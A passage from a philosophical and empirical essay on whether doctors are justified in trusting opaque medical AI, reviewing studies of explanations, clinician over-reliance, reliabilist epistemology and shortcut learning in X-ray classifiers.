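Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested more informative explanations. Their system named features that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% alone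 and 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this further increase could easily be due to chance.

The explanations had a clearer effect on the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by about 12%, and on their trust in the system's decisions, which rose by about 18%. With explanations, the clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses instead of 63%, though this difference too could be due to chance. The explained version displayed how certain the system was, but the clinicians' average trust score was nearly the same when it was confident (6.95) as when it was uncertain (6.96).

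### Whether later studies agree

In a follow-up by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Of them, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The paper suggests several reasons why this result was better than the 2024 study's: the classifier was more accurate, participants had fewer other tasks, and they saw only the explanation in which the system was most confident.

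However, the dermatologists saw each image first with only the diagnosis and later with the explanation too, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. The paper responds that doctors remember medical images poorly. That makes it less likely that they recalled particular images, but they could still have improved with practice. They also agreed with the classifier slightly more often when it gave explanations (658 of 753 cases) than when it didn't (644). The classifier had scored 86.5% on similar images, higher than the dermatologists, so agreeing with it more often could by itself have raised their accuracy.

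Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance directly. Ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of the model's training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when clinicians saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with the explanation. Neither improvement from the explanations was statistically significant, and with ten participants only a large effect would have been.

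Explanations affected participants very differently, which the averages don't show. They raised one participant's agreement with the model from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%. Nothing the team knew about participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly, but reported trust did not. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues with similarly mixed results, in which explanations could raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

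In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw a model's recommendation, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, although confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

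The team then kept the model's recommended doses for ten cases but shuffled the explanations so that they made no medical sense. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians were apparently reading the explanations and not just reacting to their presence. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much worse the clinicians' doses became.

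*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map.

Like the earlier studies, the later ones mostly found that the output itself helps much more than the explanation. Still, the average effect of genuine explanations on accuracy was positive in every one of these experiments, though not always significant. Explanations may therefore have a small real benefit. But the same pattern would appear if they only made clinicians agree more often with models that were usually right, and in Jabbour's experiment they did little to help when the model was biased.

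### Advice from language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked unaided, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, now a very old model. Of these three, one group saw only a diagnosis, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

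Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4's advice was correct, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning. With bare diagnoses, they followed 25.0% or 30.6% of the wrong ones, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The reasoning therefore didn't make them better at rejecting errors than a bare diagnosis did. Asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. They kept their advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a comparison restricted to cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong.

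Radiologists did worst on errors when they were shown the list of five. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it wasn't. The list contained more medical information than a bare diagnosis, yet it made over-reliance much more common. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list makes people less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it.

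Another way to support an answer is to cite medical sources. Citations can supply the kind of medical grounds that Mary's doctor lacked, though they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered, saw a language model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

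Much depended on whether a physician thought that at least one passage supported the model's answer:

| | A passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the citations seemed to support them. Apparent support was still useful evidence, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others. A physician who accepted answers that seemed supported would usually be right, but would have little protection when such an answer was wrong. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so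 some wrong answers may have been more tempting regardless of their citations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but that biased responses greatly reduced this gain and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Why explanations can persuade without informing

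One possible cause is that an explanation looks like evidence even when it contains none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) discusses research on "placebic" explanations, which persuade by appearing informative but have no useful content. Chanda and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which even randomly selected citations raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers. The shuffled insulin explanations suggest that clinicians are harder to fool when the content is plainly absurd, so a passage that is about the right disease but doesn't establish the answer is probably more dangerous.

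Doctors may also read their own reasons into an explanation, a worry Holm reports about heat maps, and then take the explanation as confirmation. In the 2024 melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians trusted the system more when its stated features matched their own, but the correlation was very weak (0.087), so such agreement is unlikely to explain much of the rise in trust.

Time pressure probably contributes to over-reliance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance in some studies to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. But time pressure can't be the whole cause, because Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit and their radiologists still followed many wrong diagnoses.

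Lack of training is another plausible cause, since few doctors have learned what a heat map can and can't show. But general instruction may not be enough. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had been trained in AI. Practice with feedback might work better. The physicians in the citation experiment never learned whether the model's answers were correct, so they couldn't discover when its citations had misled them.

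### Whether better explanations would help

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations. Jabbour similarly says that "there's still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools". Given the interpretability gap, heat maps might be expected to help little. The two dermatology studies fit this reply, since accuracy rose clearly only when the system showed fewer and more dependable explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also describes a study that deliberately included both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved clinicians' overall record of agreeing with the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

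Anyone who replies that the tested explanations were poor needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on whether the explanations helped. If every explanation that fails to help counts as poor for that reason, no experiment could show that explanations don't work. By one reasonable standard, the explanations of Jabbour's biased models were good, because they exposed the irrelevant feature the models were using. A clearer explanation also does harm if it makes a wrong output more persuasive.

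A suitable experiment would vary the correctness of the output and the quality of the explanation separately. Chanda and colleagues propose this for citations, and the same design could test explanations of a model's workings. Doctors would first answer alone, then see the same mixture of right and wrong outputs with no explanation, with an explanation whose faithfulness the researchers had checked by altering the inputs and rerunning the model, or with a plausible explanation unrelated to the model. If only the faithful explanations helped doctors reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, the defence would be correct. If the plausible explanations worked equally well, the benefit would not come from faithfulness.

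Each group in the experiment would need to judge roughly 350 wrong outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 60% to 70%, assuming independent decisions. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, so the actual number would be higher. The experiment should also include different kinds of error, because a faithful explanation can expose a model that relied on bone density, but not one that used all the right signs appropriately and was wrong because the patient was unusual.

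### What the experiments mean for the Explanation View

These experiments test whether explanations help doctors rely on the right outputs. The Explanation View is a different claim, that a doctor without an explanation isn't justified in using an opaque output. Someone could hold it even if explanations never improved a diagnosis, perhaps because they think doctors owe patients like Mary the reasons for a recommendation. Even a large benefit wouldn't prove the view. If explanations raised doctors' accuracy from 90% to 95%, doctors without them might still be justified by their 90% accuracy.

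The results weaken the argument that doctors need explanations to catch errors. An explanation can reveal an error to someone who knows what to look for, but in Jabbour's experiment most of the harm remained even though the explanations pointed to the fault. The clinicians who saw them arguably received what the Explanation View requires, an explanation that made it possible to understand the output. A supporter could reply that doctors must actually understand and assess the explanation. This requirement is more plausible, but a hospital couldn't meet it just by adding a heat map to the screen.

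## Whether a good track record can justify belief without an explanation

The Validation View is right only if a good record in proper tests is enough to justify using an output, and so presumably to make believing it reasonable. Showing that the evidence for explanations is weak does not establish this. Suppose a doctor uses a chest X-ray classifier that has done well on thousands of test images from similar hospitals. It flags a new patient for pneumonia, and the doctor believes the diagnosis on that basis but can't say what in the image led to it. Whether the belief is justified depends partly on what justification is, and epistemologists disagree about that.

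### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that only reasons a person can access, for instance by reflecting on experiences, memories and arguments, can justify their beliefs. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on facts the person can't access, such as whether their eyesight is good.

Two doctors might read identical reports of a successful test and get the same score for similar patients. The first doctor's report is honest, but the second's is a skilful forgery, and the model it describes does no better than guessing. An internalist will say that their beliefs are equally justified, because both doctors have the same reasons. An externalist can say that only the first doctor's belief is justified. Both verdicts have some appeal, since nobody would blame the second doctor for her belief, yet it is no more likely to be true than a guess.

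Internalism doesn't imply the Explanation View. A report of a successful test is a reason a doctor can access, so an internalist could accept the classifier's result without asking how the classifier works.

### Goldman's reliabilism

The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, in which a belief is justified, in the theory's simplest form, if it results from a reliable process. Alvin Goldman first formulated the theory in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, though it may sometimes fail. A single success doesn't show that a process is reliable.

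Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's espresso machine analogy. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, today's cup is no guide to tomorrow's. This is true even if the drinker knows nothing about how the machine works.

The theory fits ordinary perception well. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they relied on, and a small child can recognise a face without having any views about whether eyesight is reliable. It would be strange to call all these beliefs unjustified.

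### The clairvoyant and the human thermometer

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilist theories of justification in 1980 with the case of Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable for certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the idea that such powers exist or that he has one. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. The belief is justified under the simple version of reliabilism, but BonJour thinks it is irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch.

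A doctor with a validated model is in a better position than Norman, because the doctor knows where the belief came from and has evidence that the source is usually right. Norman is more like a doctor who notices an unfamiliar number on the screen, labelled "pneumonia", and believes it without knowing who built the program or whether anyone has tested it. That doctor is careless even if the program is excellent. If Norman had written down his hunches for a year, checked them against the newspapers, and found that 98 out of 100 were right, it would seem reasonable for him to believe the next one, although he would still not know how clairvoyance works.

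In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he doesn't know why he keeps having such thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature.

Unlike Truetemp, a doctor who reads a score on a screen can tell it apart from their own opinion and ask about its record. The doctor would be in Truetemp's position if the hospital's software, without the doctor's knowledge, sharpened any region of an X-ray that a network had rated as suspicious. The doctor would seem to see haze there and would form accurate beliefs without knowing their source. Telling the doctor about the software and its test results would solve this problem, even if nobody explained the network.

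Goldman's 1979 theory already held that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led them to give it up. Epistemologists call information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have a *defeater*. For a doctor, a defeater might be a biopsy that contradicts the score, or the news that the hospital has replaced its scanner since the test. Norman has no such information. Goldman later replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign of it.

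Both cases count against the idea that a model's reliability is enough to justify belief even when nobody has evidence that the model is reliable. They do little to weaken the Validation View, which requires tests.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They interpret the "epistemically relevant elements" in Humphreys's definition of opacity as the steps of a justification. A process is then opaque to someone who can't access all of these steps and check them in a finite time. If believing a result required doing so, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations, and Durán and Formanek want to avoid this sceptical conclusion. Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine. The combined argument runs roughly as follows:

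1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process.
2. A computational process can be reliable even if nobody can survey all its steps.
3. Evidence from outside the process, such as a comparison with known outcomes, can show that it is reliable.
4. Evidence of this kind shows that a particular medical algorithm is reliable.
5. So a doctor is justified in believing the algorithm's results without surveying its steps.

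Durán and Jongsma imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right, but they need a further moral justification to administer it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 4 has to be established separately for every system. The argument also leaves open how reliable a system must be. Durán and Formanek say that a reliable simulation's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process whose first results were right by luck. But a system can be more reliable than such a process and still be wrong too often to guide chemotherapy.

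Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't justify belief in an algorithm's output. To see inside the algorithm, a doctor uses a second program, which might produce a heat map. This program is as opaque to the doctor as the algorithm, so the doctor needs a reason to think that it describes the algorithm correctly. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

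This is a fair objection to heat maps, some of which barely change when researchers randomise the network. It doesn't apply to an additive model whose curves a doctor can read directly, and it is weak against a counterfactual that anyone can check by rerunning the model. Appeals to reliability face a similar regress. A validation study depends on accurate labels, and if a program extracted these from written reports, somebody has to validate that program too. Durán and Formanek accept that trust in results requires a chain of reliable processes, and admit they can't say where it ends. In medicine the chain can often end with something doctors already rely on, such as a biopsy or what happened to the patient later.

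### The evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence, which Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators. The table splits the first, verification and validation, into two and shows what each indicator might mean for an X-ray classifier.

| Indicator | In a simulation | For an X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves the model's equations correctly | The software loads images correctly and gives the same scores on the hospital's computers as in the laboratory |
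| Validation | Results match measurements | Scores match known diagnoses in new patients |
| Robustness analysis | Models built in different ways give the same result | Networks with different designs and training images agree |
| History of successes and failures | Developers reuse methods that worked and drop those that failed | Developers choose a design with a good record on X-rays and check for known shortcuts, such as chest drains |
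| Expert knowledge | Experts approve the assumptions and the expected range of results | Radiologists define the findings, check the labels and question odd scores |

These indicators carry different weight. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source for most simulations, and consider verification and validation stronger. Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because experts often have the final say in medicine. But if a hospital buys a classifier because it detects things that radiologists miss, the radiologists' view that its outputs are plausible is fairly weak evidence that it is reliable.

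### Whether the indicators fit opaque models

Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that medical AI requires adjusting some of the indicators and adding new ones. The poor fit is clearest for robustness analysis. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the world into a grid with travel between the cells. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were very close. The second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected, and the researchers could trace the difference to its assumption that people mix evenly.

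Two neural networks that agree about an X-ray provide weaker evidence, because nobody can list and compare their assumptions. If both learned from the same hospital's images, they may have learned the same shortcut. Verification is also less informative for a network. A simulation often implements equations that scientists already have reason to believe, but a classifier has no such equations for pneumonia. Verification can therefore show that the classifier computes correctly, but not that its calculations are a sound way to detect pneumonia. The justification for trusting it has to come almost entirely from validation.

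Critics also question the role of transparency in the theory. Durán and Jongsma say that more transparency is not always necessary, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out this confusion and think the first claim fits reliabilism better. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes the reliabilist approach but argues that Durán and Jongsma fail to distinguish between types of opacity and so underestimate what some transparency methods can contribute.

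It seems sensible to say that transparency can be useful evidence of reliability but is not necessary. If a developer discovers from a heat map that a classifier responds to chest drains, and confirms this by editing images, the developer has reason to doubt the classifier's record on patients without one. But accepting this evidence blurs the distinction between testing an algorithm and looking inside it.

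Ferrario and Loi also make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that a theory is externalist if it counts reliability alone as enough to justify belief, even when no one has tested it, and that Durán and Formanek's theory doesn't do this. An internalist can agree that evidence of a method's reliability is a good reason to believe its results, so a doctor who needs such evidence still needs reasons for the belief.

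Durán and Formanek's theory supports this reading. They object that ordinary reliabilism can't explain why scientists check their methods. In their version, a researcher can believe a result without first justifying the method, but must give reasons if asked why a particular way of verifying it is reliable. This makes the theory more sensible and less distinctively externalist. It also suggests a division of labour in medicine, in which the people who tested the classifier can defend the test in detail and the doctor knows that competent people carried it out. An internalist could count the doctor's knowledge as a reason for belief.

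In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that they never meant their list of indicators to be fixed. Developers can add to it and rank its items, and different indicators support different degrees of trust. They accept a suggestion from Grote's commentary that a measure of a model's uncertainty about each output could count as an indicator, in combination with others. They still present their theory as an alternative to transparency that doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings. Their reply addresses the complaint that the original list was incomplete, but doesn't explain how transparency could have been necessary.

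### Durán's later versions

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, states the view more strongly: someone is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Durán calls this view externalist and transparency internalist, using "internal" to mean inside the algorithm, whereas epistemologists usually use it to mean accessible to the believer. A doctor can read a test report, which is outside the algorithm, but nobody can usefully access the effect of one weight among 8 million, which is inside it. A theory can therefore be externalist in Durán's sense and internalist in the usual one.

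Durán now groups the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of scientific and expert knowledge in building the system, and scrutiny by the wider community, including debate and attempts to replicate results. None is enough alone. Reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because it concerns how the system would perform across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't yet come up.

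The main example is a network that computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify more than 1,850 photographs of faces as criminal or non-criminal. Its AUC was 0.954, and its accuracy fell to 48% when they retrained it with random labels, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's output would not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to research on crime.

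The conclusion is surely right, but the record was also poor evidence. The labels recorded whether people were wanted or convicted, not whether they had committed crimes. About 40% of the photographs were of "criminals", far more than one would expect in most places. Someone who thinks a good record is enough can say that this was a record of the wrong thing in the wrong population. To show that scientific knowledge is needed as well, Durán would need a case where the record is good and relevant but the belief still seems unjustified. Durán allows that an output with no scientific theory behind it can gain support later, for instance from clinical trials.

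Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers an objection from Humphreys about rare but serious errors. Suppose a classifier is right about 9,999 X-rays and then confidently clears a patient whose lung is almost completely white. Its error rate is tiny, but a radiologist who made that mistake would lose colleagues' trust. Humphreys thinks one such error can be enough for us to stop calling an algorithm reliable.

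Durán replies by tracing the error to an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one case, NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing its reliability had considered this possibility. If the error might be random, Durán proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions, since an identical error would suggest a systematic fault.

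Rerunning could reveal a passing hardware fault, but it will seldom help with a trained classifier, which normally gives the same image the same score. Almost all its serious errors will therefore look systematic, and someone will have to find the cause, which is hard with an opaque model. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names opacity about errors as one of three main challenges to computational reliabilism. Another is that an artefact's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability. Rare errors may also matter to whether a doctor *knows* something, if knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false.

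### Which record counts

Even with perfect test data, it may be unclear how reliable a process is. Suppose two clinics each use a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 people. At the first clinic 1% of them are ill, and at the second 10% are.

| | 1% ill | 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive result | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 495 of 9,900 | 450 of 9,000 |
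| All results that are correct | 9,495 of 10,000 (95%) | 9,450 of 10,000 (94.5%) |
| Positive results that are correct | 90 of 585 (15%) | 900 of 1,350 (67%) |
| Negative results that are correct | 9,405 of 9,415 (99.9%) | 8,550 of 8,650 (98.8%) |

A doctor at the first clinic sees a positive result and believes that the patient is ill. The process behind this belief can accurately be described as "believing the test result", which is right about 95% of the time, so the belief looks justified. It can also accurately be described as "believing a positive result at this clinic", which is right 15% of the time, so the patient is probably healthy. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The process behind any belief belongs to many types that differ in reliability, and reliabilism cannot determine whether the belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

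The doctor believes that this patient is ill, so the relevant figure is how often the program's positive results are correct. That figure has to come from a population with about the same proportion of ill people as the patient's clinic. Overall accuracy is the wrong figure because a program that labelled everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time at the first clinic without detecting a single ill person.

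This still doesn't settle how narrow the group should be. The patient may also be 85, have one lung, and have had her X-ray taken on a portable machine. A detailed enough description fits only her, and the process is then either 100% or 0% reliable. One proposal is to count only beliefs with the same content, formed from inputs similar to the actual one. But two X-rays that look alike to a radiologist may differ in ways that affect a network's output, so it is hard to say which images are similar without knowing something about what the network responds to.

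Narrower groups also provide less evidence. If positive results were correct for 1,800 of 2,000 patients in general, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 91%. If they were correct for 18 of 20 patients like this one, the rate is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A hospital should probably use the narrowest group that has enough patients and differs from other patients in a way likely to affect the result.

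Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment. This suggests that success in one country was weak evidence about another, although disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

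Because of the generality problem, "this model is reliable" is an incomplete statement, though testing is still useful. A doctor needs to know which patients and which kind of result a reliability figure describes, and whether their own patient belongs in that group. An externalist might say that a belief could be justified without this information, but a doctor who lacked it could easily confuse the 95% figure with the 15% one.

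### Medicines that nobody can explain

Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers still can't say why it works. London thinks medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering, so it is unreasonable to expect doctors always to know why a treatment is effective. If trials are enough to justify prescribing lithium, tests might also be enough to justify using an opaque model.

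Medical history also gives this argument some support, because plausible explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death in these patients. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

Critics reply that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know its mechanism but does know why it is a reasonable choice for this patient: the patient has unstable moods, the trials included people of a similar age, and a known share of them improved. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, the doctor may learn only the treatment's estimated chance of success, not which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. If published trials support the treatment for the patient's illness, the doctor can rely on those and treat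 the model's output as a useful suggestion. The recommendation is harder to justify when researchers have tested the treatment only for other illnesses.

The reply is right that a single drug differs from a model that chooses among many. Suppose 1,000 patients follow a model's recommendations. The model recommends an unusual drug to 20 of them, and all 20 do badly. If 800 of the other 980 do well, the model's success rate is still 80%. In a trial of lithium, the success of other drugs can't conceal a failure like this. The average result can still conceal a group of patients for whom lithium doesn't work, so the problem is partly one that all averages share. A separate trial of the unusual drug would solve the problem without an explanation of the model.

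The reply is weaker against a classifier that answers a single question. A doctor can know who took part in its tests, how often its positive results were correct, and whether this patient resembles those people, which is much the same as what doctors know about lithium. The doctor still doesn't know which features of this X-ray raised the score, but a doctor prescribing lithium also can't say what in a particular patient's brain will make the drug work.

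### Whether doctors are any more transparent

Supporters of opaque models often complain of a double standard. A radiologist who recognises pneumonia can point to the haze but can't describe how her brain turned patterns of light into a diagnosis. The reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led her to it. If this opacity made beliefs unjustified, much ordinary medical judgment would be unjustified too. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that medical AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions.

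People know much more about how other people go wrong than about how opaque networks do. A tired radiologist may miss a small nodule, but is unlikely to call a lung healthy because of the brand of scanner. An opaque network might make that second mistake, and its high average accuracy would not reveal it. Human perception is therefore easier to rely on outside formal tests. This is a good reason to test networks on a wider range of cases than one would use for a radiologist, and to be more careful with them when conditions change.

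If a tested record is what justifies relying on an opaque source, we may have better grounds for trusting some classifiers than the doctors who use them, at least on the narrow questions the classifiers have been tested on. Doctors' training and exams provide some evidence of reliability, but few hospitals have measured how often each radiologist is right across thousands of patients whose outcomes are known. In CheXNet's test, the radiologists often disagreed with one another.

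## How a model's reliability is tested and how the tests mislead

A model's track record can justify believing one of its outputs only if the record covers cases like the one at hand, and many published records don't. Developers and hospitals can test a model at four levels, and tests at higher levels usually take longer and cost more.

| Test | What a good result gives reason to believe | What it leaves open |
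|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the same hospital | The model will do about as well on further cases from that source | Whether it works anywhere else |
| Cases from other hospitals | Its success doesn't depend on one hospital's peculiarities | Whether it works on live data, and whether it detects the disease or something that goes with it |
| Prospective use | It works on current patients, with data as they arrive | Whether patients are better off |
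| Randomised trial | Using it changes results in that setting | Whether the effect lasts or carries over to other settings |

### Held-out cases

If the test cases are a random sample from some population, the share that a model gets right is probably close to its accuracy across that population. Grote and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which makes "probably" precise. For N test cases and a difference d between measured and true accuracy:

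chance of a difference of d or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2 × N × d²)

With 1,000 cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.35%. With 420 cases, the size of CheXNet's test set, the chance is at most 24%.

This guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. An unlucky sample can still give a misleading result, and the developer can't tell this from the result itself. The guarantee also covers only one use of the test set. If a developer tries 20 models on the same 1,000 cases and reports the best result, the chance that at least one of the 20 figures is off by five points or more could be as high as 27% (20 × 1.35%). If one is, it may well be the figure reported.

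Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can test a language model on unseen data if its training text included most of the internet. A high score on medical exam questions may partly reflect memorization.

Patients at other hospitals fall outside the guarantee, and researchers had to learn from some embarrassing cases how much this matters.

### A classifier that could recognise hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied none of the training data.

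The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling program there also counted pneumonias that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. As a result, about 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose someone ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one without looking at any of them, and then compares a random X-ray with pneumonia to a random one without:

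pneumonia from Mount Sinai, other from the NIH: 0.915 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of pairs, all in the right order

both from the same hospital: about 25% of pairs, half in the right order by luck

total: 73 + 12.5 ≈ 86%

Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking on their test set. A network could exploit the difference only if it could tell the hospitals apart, so the researchers trained one to do that. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each source.

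They then showed that such differences could produce the pattern they had seen. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the trained network scored 0.739 on held-out cases and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on held-out cases but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

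The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is easy to misread, because the original network did no worse in Indiana than at either place where it had trained. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai cases alone and 0.733 on the NIH cases alone, so 0.931 did not describe its performance at any single hospital. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have shown this without outside data or any explanation of the network.

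Explanations played a small part in this discovery. Heat maps showed that the network trained to recognise hospitals often responded to the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, but most other parts of the image also identified the hospital. People found another difference only by looking through the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from the wards, and its X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was less common in that department, so even a network built for one hospital could have used the type of scanner to help predict pneumonia.

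### COVID-19 classifiers and their shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams made shortcuts almost inevitable by taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, using positive images largely from figures in scientific publications and negative ones from the NIH.

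DeGrave and colleagues' model for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out cases from the collection it was trained on, but only 0.70 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, the AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out cases to 0.76 on the first collection. Simpler models did no better on outside data. Relabelling the Spanish images so that only patients with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive didn't close the gap either.

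The outside test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that indicate left or right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The team also trained a second network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. This network made the lungs hazier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers.

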